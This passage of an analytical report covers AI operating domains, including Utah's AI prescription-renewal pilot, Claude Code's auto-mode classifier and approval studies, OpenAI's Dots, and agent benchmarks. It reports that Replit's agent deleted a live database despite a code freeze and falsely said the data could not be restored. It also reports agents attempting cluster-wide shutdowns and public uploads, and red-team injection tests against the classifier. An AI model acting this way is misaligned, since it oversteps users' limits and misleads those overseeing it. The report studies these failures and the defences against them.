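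In the same May 2026 memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It also proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and that patients taking them see a doctor after about 90 days. Narrowing the domain was the right response, but the state had already launched the pilot with these drugs on the list.

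### Evidence before the launch

Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that compared its AI with board-certified clinicians. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

The study tested urgent care, not prescription renewals. An urgent-care patient describes a new problem, while a renewal patient may feel fine and not know that the drug has become dangerous. The study didn't test whether the AI would detect that danger. The AI's agreement with a clinician also doesn't show that the treatment was right, since both could miss the same thing.

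### Opening the domain in stages

The state's answer to this gap was to have doctors review the first cases and then gradually do less.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This is a sensible way to open a domain, because the AI works on real requests while doctors can still stop its mistakes. But 250 patients is a small number for 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 per drug. Common drugs will take up most of the reviews, so the AI could reach phase two without having renewed some of the riskier ones. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be a much better test, but the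 agreement counts patients across the whole list.

Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, they could only rule out an error rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence. If they still found none after 1,250 patients, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would include 240 dangerous ones. In phase three, doctors would see at most 10% of renewals.

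Doctronic's agreement also lists what to measure but sets no passing scores. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs under an agreement from March 2026. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

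### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's early results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. The table converts the published percentages into outcomes per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
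| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor would renew | 43 |
| | Neither doctor would renew without more information | 22 |
| Transfer to a doctor (280) | Doctor agreed with the transfer | 193 |
| | Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, well below the standard for Legion. Doctronic's figure rises to 97% if approval by either doctor is enough to count a renewal as appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed just the cases where the first had objected, so this step could only raise the score. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor.

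Some disagreement is normal, since doctors also disagree with each other, and asking for a blood test is different from finding a dangerous mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, rates the disagreements as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. This is mildly encouraging, but a doctor had authorised every prescription, so the results reflect the AI and its reviewers together.

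Reviewers may also agree with the AI too easily. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. Doctors could reduce this bias by recording their own decision before seeing the AI's. The state has begun an independent review, which should be more informative than Doctronic's figures.

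Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The 87 overly cautious transfers burdened patients and doctors, but a tuned system would also renew some prescriptions that the old one transferred correctly, and the old system's agreement rate wouldn't apply to those renewals. The state's AI office seems to be in no hurry for the change. It wrote in the data sheet on the results that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

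The status report also mentions that outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation of the AI. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The second point is more convincing, because someone trying to trick the AI is not a typical user.

### Who is liable and what the state learns

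Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, and the company must also cover any claims against the state that arise from the pilot. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to take action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. These changes would also give Doctronic a stronger financial reason to transfer risky cases.

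Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report harm to patients, but only harm it "becomes aware" of. A patient who has a serious bleed will probably go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic, so the company may not find out. The state could find more of these cases by having someone contact a random sample of patients a few weeks after their renewals.

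### Doctors' objections and the state's reply

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had heard about the pilot only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused the next day. They replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

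This is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about what happens when doctors stop approving renewals in advance, which is the purpose of the pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the suspension, also worries that doctors under pressure to work quickly will approve the AI's decisions without properly checking them. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

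ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic was still in phase one but expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and may have authority over the software. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. If so, the state would be giving up most of the reviews in the original agreement and would need strong phase-one results to justify that.

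Utah has meanwhile let other companies go further. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that can write a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. Doctors review its work in three stages. Starting a drug is a different decision from continuing one, so Doctronic's results are weak evidence for letting an AI write first prescriptions. The state did at least write a separate agreement, and acne is a less dangerous condition to start with than heart disease.

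Utah's record is too limited to show whether an AI can safely renew prescriptions alone, and the state acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. An older medical system with a narrow domain has a much better record.

### An eye test that refers patients to specialists

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. A worker in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a specialist reading the images first. The original domain was limited to adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with a particular model of camera.

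Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites and analyzed the results from 819 patients. An independent center graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the system's results. The system detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). The researchers had set pass marks in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

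Michael Abràmoff founded the company that made the software, but the study's design left him little room to influence the result. The study was also a better test than Utah's, because it compared the AI with a more accurate measurement instead of asking doctors whether they agreed. Renewals are harder to test this way, since there is often no single right answer.

Detecting the disease helps only if the patient gets treated. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test during a clinic visit or to an ordinary referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group had the test, while only 22% of the others saw an eye doctor within six months. But only 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result (64%) went on to see a specialist. Liu and colleagues (2021) had earlier found a figure of about 55% among adults at an American clinic, compared with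 19% for past referrals.

We can combine the two steps to estimate how many people with the disease reach a specialist. The figures come from different groups of patients, so the estimate is only an illustration.

| Sensitivity of the test | Referred patients who see a specialist | People who reach a specialist, per 100 with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 50% | 44 |
| 87% | 64% | 56 |
| 100% | 64% | 64 |
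| 87% | 90% | 78 |

A perfect test would help 8 more people out of every 100, while raising attendance to 90% would help more than 20. Getting results immediately may improve attendance. In a randomised trial in Rwanda that used a different AI system, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) found that 52% of patients who got their result immediately went to their referral appointment, compared with 40% of those who waited several days for a human grader.

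Doctronic's transfers could fail in the same way. The early results show whether its doctors thought a transfer was justified, but the state also needs to know how many transferred patients got their medicine or saw a doctor before their pills ran out.

### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that authorises a fixed system has to decide what happens when the developer updates it. Patients may be stuck with an outdated version if every update needs a new application, but if no update needs one, the evidence will soon describe a version no longer in use. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of this second problem in Utah, where Doctronic might make significant changes with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

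The FDA's solution is a predetermined change control plan, which Congress explicitly authorised in 2022. In the plan, the developer lists the changes it intends to make, assesses their risks, and describes how it will test each one and what score the new version must reach. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then make those changes without a new application if the new version passes the tests. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so the maker of an eye test could use a plan to add a second camera, but generally not to start detecting a different disease.

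This is a validated extension that the regulator has approved beforehand, and it would suit Doctronic's drug list well. Under Utah's agreement, the office's director can amend the safety rules in writing after consulting the licensing division, but the agreement doesn't specify what evidence an amendment requires. A plan could let Doctronic add a drug once independent doctors had reviewed 300 of its renewals and found none dangerous, which would rule out an error rate above 1%. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, so the state could set such a test now, before it knows the results.

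Plans like this are harder to apply when an agent runs on a general language model. Adding a drug changes one part of the domain, but replacing the model can change every decision, including which cases the agent transfers. The developer could run the new model on thousands of stored conversations within hours, but the new model may ask different questions, and the stored conversations don't include patients' answers to those. A plan for an agent should therefore require a partial return to phase one when the model is replaced, with doctors again approving the first few hundred renewals before they reach a pharmacy.

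## Coding and computer-using agents that ask for approval

Doctronic's AI can renew only the drugs on a list. Nobody could write a similar list for a coding agent, whose tasks might range from fixing a typo to rebuilding a payment system. Companies that sell agents for general use instead set permissions that determine which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach, and which actions need approval.

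Permission to edit a folder is a different kind of boundary from a truck's operating domain. Aurora tests its truck in certain conditions before letting it drive in them, but a developer who lets an agent edit a folder hasn't tested whether the agent is good at everything it might do there. The permission limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

### Permission layers in a coding agent

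Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer starts it in a project folder and gives it a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent then reads the code, edits files and runs commands to test the result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, reports that under the original defaults, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to edit a file or run a command, and could write only to the folder where the user had started it. Users can also run it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

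In August 2026, Anthropic began starting most new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system sorts them.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Read or search files | It goes ahead. |
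| Edit a file in the project folder | It goes ahead, because the developer can review and undo the edit later. |
| Run most commands, fetch a web page, or change a file elsewhere | The classifier allows or blocks the action. |
| Send code or passwords to an outside service | The classifier should always block this. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. |

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, switching off logs and changing shared systems without review.

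When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and asks the user. If nobody is there, the program shuts down. Stopping is usually much easier for an agent than for a truck, although an agent that stops halfway through changing a live system could leave it broken.

### A personal agent with its own computer

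OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on", meaning they keep working when the user isn't talking to them. Each dot has its own computer. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose which apps to connect and what the dot can do on its own, and can pause it at any time.

ChatGPT's approval settings for connected apps resemble Claude Code's. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists three options: always ask, read without asking, or carry out low-risk actions without asking. Users can also write their own rules for a dot, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

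Some approvals cover much more than others. Before a dot buys something, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). That approval covers one purchase. To let a dot sign in to a website, the user approves a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires (Xcelcor, 2026, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*). A user who approves a login so that the dot can check a delivery date may also have enabled it to cancel the order, unless other rules or checks prevent that.

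Dots can also gather the relevant facts on their own and ask for approval just before a consequential step. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

OpenAI has extended this boundary quickly. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers, partly to learn how people use them, and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan in December. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time. In a related product for businesses, an agent asks by default before it changes anything in a connected app, but customers can set some of these actions to "Never ask", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

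### How people respond to approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. These rates suggest that people have stopped reading the prompts, but they don't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. How people respond to the dangerous requests matters more than the overall approval rate.

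Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Bainbridge's point that people can't keep watch for long when very little happens.

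The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose company depends on a database may be more careful about a command that deletes it. But the harmful commands were meant to be obvious, and real ones may be harder to recognise.

Many users skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow any Python script, which can do almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In trucking, the company widens the operating domain, whereas the user of a coding agent can widen it in a few seconds, without any evidence that the agent is ready.

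### Habit or better supervision

People may have a good reason to stop approving each action. Anthropic studied how users supervise its agents in early 2026, and jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, gives the main figures. New users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 or more sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after each message.)

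Experienced users may have moved to a better form of supervision, in which they let the agent work and step in when it goes in the wrong direction instead of approving every small step. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, describes the change as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that the product asked for approval by default, so some users may simply have taken time to find the settings they wanted.

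However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better supervision. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by rejecting it. Once the user turns on automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the user pays less attention and catches fewer mistakes.

Interrupting also depends on the user noticing the problem without being prompted. That can work when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but not when a command deletes a database in a second or the user is away. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch the screen for that long.

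Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do review an agent's decisions when the question is worth their time. Because a plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, users can compare it with what they wanted. An agent that asks for approval of one plan and two risky commands will probably get more careful answers than one that asks about 100 commands.

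The agent can also reduce the burden by asking when it is unsure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that on the hardest tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a copy of the study's main findings on the forum of CFA UK, an investment association. But *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of coding sessions by real users, found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users corrected the agent after it had finished more often than they interrupted it.

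The two studies cover different users, and SWE-chat's figures aren't limited to hard tasks, so both could be accurate. Neither shows how often the agent should have asked. An agent that asks in 3% of turns may be asking about the right things, or it may be failing to ask most of the times it misunderstands the request. To find out, researchers would need to review a sample of turns in which the agent didn't ask.

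### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic also ran the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment through auto mode, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reported how often each side caught a command the other missed, and the remaining numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
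| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

A person who clicks through approval prompts adds almost nothing to a decent automatic classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The classifier does worse on real mistakes. It missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had attempted a dangerous action beyond what its user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

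Users are well placed to catch this type of mistake because they know what they meant. The classifier could trigger a question to the user whenever consent is unclear, but every extra question makes people less likely to read the next one. The classifier currently blocks only about one harmless action in 250. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar automatic review, reports that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

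Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is encouraging but less reliable than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm is overall.

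Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to trick Claude models through hidden instructions failed in auto mode. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so it is less informative than a test of 720 different attacks. The models also resisted almost all of the attacks with auto mode switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

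Whether the new default is a validated extension depends on how carefully the user reviewed commands before. The evidence Anthropic gathered before the change favors auto mode over review by a user who approves nearly everything. For someone who reads every command, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review for risky changes to live systems. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, but it published the classifier's miss rate along with the favorable results.

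In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. It had used its findings to improve auto mode in all of its products, but the published figures cover only Claude Code, so there is less public evidence for this step. An agent that sends email or edits shared documents can cause harm in different ways, and a sent email can't be undone the way a code edit can.

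### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Replit also hosts its customers' apps, and the agent had access to the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the contents of the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

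The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The agent had also written that it "panicked", which many news reports repeated. That isn't good evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it ran a command.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, classifies the agent as semi-autonomous. The agent was working on a task Lemkin had given it, but it issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one.

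The most important missing boundary was between the agent and the live database. Developers normally test changes on a separate copy so that mistakes don't affect customers. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. A refund policy has the same weakness if a company writes it into a customer service agent's prompt but not into its payment tool. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also worked on a mode that let users plan changes with the agent without letting it edit the code. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or on the user choosing the right mode.

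A second missing layer was approval for destructive commands. It would have let Lemkin stop the deletion, but he might not have recognized the danger, because a harmful command can look routine. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two test tasks in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed a harmful command because the user had asked for exactly that command. In one, a program for publishing a project also replaced some of the project's source code with a comment. In the other, a routine database update also deleted three tables. A person who saw only the command's name would probably have approved it too.

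The same study proposes running each command on an isolated copy first and showing the approver what changed. In the second task, the approver could see that the command would shrink the database from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user needed. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds with this evidence, about the same as without it, and each task cost a fifth of a cent more. This looks like a cheap improvement for commands whose effects stay on one computer. It would be less useful for an email or a bank transfer, because a copy can't show how the recipient will respond.

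Lemkin also lacked reliable information about whether he could undo the damage. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. A tested backup makes a deletion easier to undo. *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Digital Applied, argues that reversibility should determine when an agent asks for approval. This is a sensible rule as long as somebody has checked that the backup works and that the agent can't delete it too.

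Anthropic's August 2026 account of auto mode describes a similar danger inside the company. During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran. If the classifier misses even 10% of such attempts, a company that runs thousands of agents will also need tighter limits on what those agents can access.

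### The case against narrow domains

The best argument for general agents is that they improve faster than companies can validate narrow ones. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores it reported for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

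A company that had spent those 13 months validating an agent for one type of project might have found at the end that a general agent could already do the work. It might also have excluded many other projects because of mistakes that newer models no longer make. Another drawback of narrow agents is that ordinary work crosses their boundaries. Fixing a fault on a website may involve reading a customer's email, changing the code and testing the page in a browser. Three separate agents would need two handoffs, and each handoff could lose information that a single agent would have kept.

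Higher success rates also make it worthwhile to delegate tasks that the agent often fails. Suppose that a job takes a person *D* hours, that reviewing the agent's attempt takes *r* hours, and that the agent succeeds with probability *s*. If the person redoes the job whenever the agent fails, the expected time is *r* + (1 − *s*)*D*. Delegating saves time when:

*r* < *sD*

If an agent has a 2.5% chance of completing a ten-hour job, delegating the job saves time only if review takes less than 15 minutes. At 41.3%, delegation saves time even if review takes four hours. This calculation ignores the cost of running the agent, but it shows why a company might reasonably use a general agent that fails more than half the time.

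### What the scores leave open

This argument assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer will probably notice a logo that looks wrong, but could miss a wrong formula in one cell of a financial model. If so, the company saves a few hours but may make a bad decision based on the wrong figures. Claude Fable 5.2 didn't complete 58.7% of the projects to a professional standard, and it is not known how many of those failures were hard to spot.

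An average score also doesn't show whether the agent is consistent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being able to succeed at a task from succeeding reliably every time. An agent could score 41.3% by always completing the same 41.3% of projects, or by having a 41.3% chance on each one. If a client needs the same kind of project three times, the first agent will complete all three if it can do that kind of project, while the second will complete all three only about 7% of the time.

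If an agent's failures are concentrated in certain kinds of project, a company can assign those to people and let the agent do the rest, which creates something like an operating domain. But no list of permitted tasks can exclude failures that are scattered at random, so someone has to check everything. Reid and colleagues describe current agents as "jagged", very good in some areas and much worse in others. Agents are strongest in software, where tests can quickly show whether code works, and weaker in areas such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the answer. Good results in coding are therefore weak evidence that a personal agent can negotiate a lease.

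The index also measures the quality of the finished work, not what the agent did to other systems along the way. Deleting a customer database can put a company out of business, unlike making a poor video. An agent could even deliver excellent work after using a password without permission.

More capable agents may still cause this kind of harm. In another of Anthropic's internal examples, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A less capable agent might have given up. More capable agents should misunderstand fewer requests, but they can also find more ways around an obstacle, including ways the user would have forbidden.

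Rising scores are a good reason to let an agent attempt more kinds of work with the same permissions, where people can review the results and undo mistakes. To decide whether to give it access to a live database or a bank account, a company instead needs to know how often the agent takes harmful actions that nobody requested, and how many of those actions the company's checks would stop.

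## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares how work changes hands in the six cases and what each system can do when no person is ready.

| Case | Main handoff | Who notices a domain exit | Time available | Is there a safe stop? | Who can widen the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks between terminals | Scheduled transfer at a terminal | Staff before departure, and the truck's own checks on the road | Hours at a terminal | Usually, on the shoulder or a frontage road | The developer, unless a truck maker or a state objects |
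| Robotaxis | Advice on request | The car | Seconds to minutes | Usually, but stopped cars can block a street | The company, with state approval in California |
| Level 3 cars | Takeover on request | The car | About ten seconds | Sometimes only in a traffic lane | The carmaker, within regulators' limits |
| Customer service agents | Transfer of the conversation | The agent, a separate algorithm, a supervisor or the customer | Minutes | Usually, if the agent hasn't changed anything yet | The company that uses the agent |
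| Prescription renewals | Referral to a doctor | The AI, the patient or a pharmacist | Days, if the patient still has pills | Not always, because a refusal can leave the patient without medicine | The company and the state together |
| Coding and computer-using agents | Approval before an action | A classifier or the user | As long as the user needs, if the agent pauses first | Usually before an action, but not always halfway through | The user, within seconds |

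The vehicles have the least time for an unplanned handoff, but many of their limits are easy to check. The software agents usually have more time, because a refund or a code change can often wait until somebody has looked at it. But their limits are usually harder to check, so an agent may not recognise that it needs help.

### Where the errors come from

A system can get a task wrong inside its domain. It can also fail to notice that it has left its domain and carry on with a task it shouldn't attempt, or notice and hand the task to a person who gets it wrong. The total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from these three errors.

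Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks, of which 5,000 lie outside the agent's domain. The agent fails to recognize 500 of these as outside its domain and hands the other 4,500 to people.

| Tasks | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 95,000 | 0.1% | 95 |
| Outside, and the agent doesn't notice | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Outside, and a person takes over | 4,500 | 2% | 90 |
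| Total | 100,000 | | 285 |

Two thirds of the agent's errors come from the 5% of tasks outside its domain, but the company would naturally advertise the agent's 99.9% accuracy inside it.

The next table shows what the company would gain from different changes, with the results rounded to whole errors.

| Change | Errors inside | Errors after unnoticed exits | Errors after handoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
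| None | 95 | 100 | 90 | 285 |
| Halve the error rate inside the domain | 48 | 100 | 90 | 238 |
| Halve the number of unnoticed exits | 95 | 50 | 95 | 240 |
| Halve the error rate after handoffs | 95 | 100 | 45 | 240 |
| Extend the domain to half of the outside tasks, with 0.1% errors on them | 98 | 50 | 45 | 193 |
| Make the same extension, but with 20% errors on the new tasks | 595 | 50 | 45 | 690 |

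Halving any one source of error helps about equally, so the company should start with whichever is easiest to reduce. Handoff errors are probably easier to reduce than errors inside the domain. They are concentrated in 4,500 tasks, and a better summary for the person taking over might prevent many of them. To reduce errors inside the domain, engineers would have to find rare mistakes among 95,000 tasks.

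Extending the domain helps most, but only if the agent is good at the new tasks. If it still gets 20% of them wrong, the total number of errors more than doubles, though the company could make the same announcement in either case.

An extension can help even if the agent makes some mistakes. At present, 190 of the 5,000 outside tasks (3.8%) go wrong, so the extension reduces errors if the agent gets fewer than 3.8% of the new tasks wrong. If reviewers check a random sample of 80 such tasks and find no errors, they can rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. This check takes little work and helps avoid the outcome in the last row of the table.

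Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If an error after an unnoticed exit does five times as much harm as other errors, perhaps because nobody discovers it for weeks, then halving the unnoticed exits prevents about five times as much harm as either of the other halvings.

The company could catch more exits by making the agent more cautious, but the agent would also hand over more tasks that it could have done itself. Each extra exit it catches prevents 0.18 errors on average, because the error rate falls from 20% to 2%. Each needless handoff adds 0.019 errors, because the error rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. The added caution reduces errors only if it causes no more than about nine needless handoffs for every extra exit the agent catches. This assumes that people also get 2% of the easier tasks wrong, which may be too pessimistic.

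The sum also uses fixed error rates, but many handoffs can fail together, as they did when San Francisco's power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

The largest source of errors probably differs between the cases. For trucks that change drivers in a yard, it is the driving itself. For customer service agents, it is leaving the operating domain without anyone noticing. For level 3 cars and coding agents, it is the handoff.

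### Where the comparison with trucks fails

A truck developer can measure many of the limits it sets, but a software agent often has to interpret a message to tell whether a case is inside its domain. A customer who writes that a new kettle "gave me a shock" may have an injury or may just dislike the price. If the agent mistakes an injury for a complaint about price, it won't hand the case to a human. Reid and colleagues note that language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so two customers with the same problem could get different treatment.

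The difference is one of degree, since a truck can mistake a turbine blade for empty road and a shop can enforce an exact limit on refunds. But the conditions a truck can measure cover more of what makes its job dangerous.

An agent's surroundings can also change when another company updates its software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker improves its accuracy for elderly patients, which changes the scores that the other two receive. Those two may now be working outside the conditions in which their makers tested them, although nobody has changed them. To detect this, the hospital would have to monitor the scores and retest the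 connected systems together.

Stopping is also harder for some agents than for a truck that can park. An agent rebooking a trip may have cancelled the old flight but not yet bought the new one. Stopping then would leave the traveller without a seat, but if the agent has misunderstood the request and continues, it may book the wrong flight.

Developers can often avoid this by changing the order of the steps. The agent could reserve the new seat before it cancels the old one, or prepare both changes and apply them together. This is easiest when one company controls every system involved. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent deals with other organisations' agents, the company that deployed it loses control over part of the process. For example, an airline can restore its own booking records but can't make a hotel in another country return a deposit.

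Another difference is that people try to mislead agents. Khlaaf distinguishes safety (preventing a system from harming its surroundings) from security (protecting the system from hostile people or conditions). A truck's operating domain mostly deals with safety, because hazards such as fog don't adapt to get past a sensor. An agent that handles refunds also faces a security problem, because a fraudster can keep rewording a request until the agent accepts it.

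Attacks can also increase the number of errors. In the invented example, 500 exits go unnoticed because the agent happens to misjudge them. An attacker who finds a message that works can send it again from many accounts. If 1,000 such messages succeed, the total rises from 285 errors to 1,285, even though the agent is as accurate as before on ordinary tasks. A test on a random sample of past requests wouldn't predict this. The company needs people who deliberately try to defeat the agent, and limits in code on what the agent can do when an attack succeeds.

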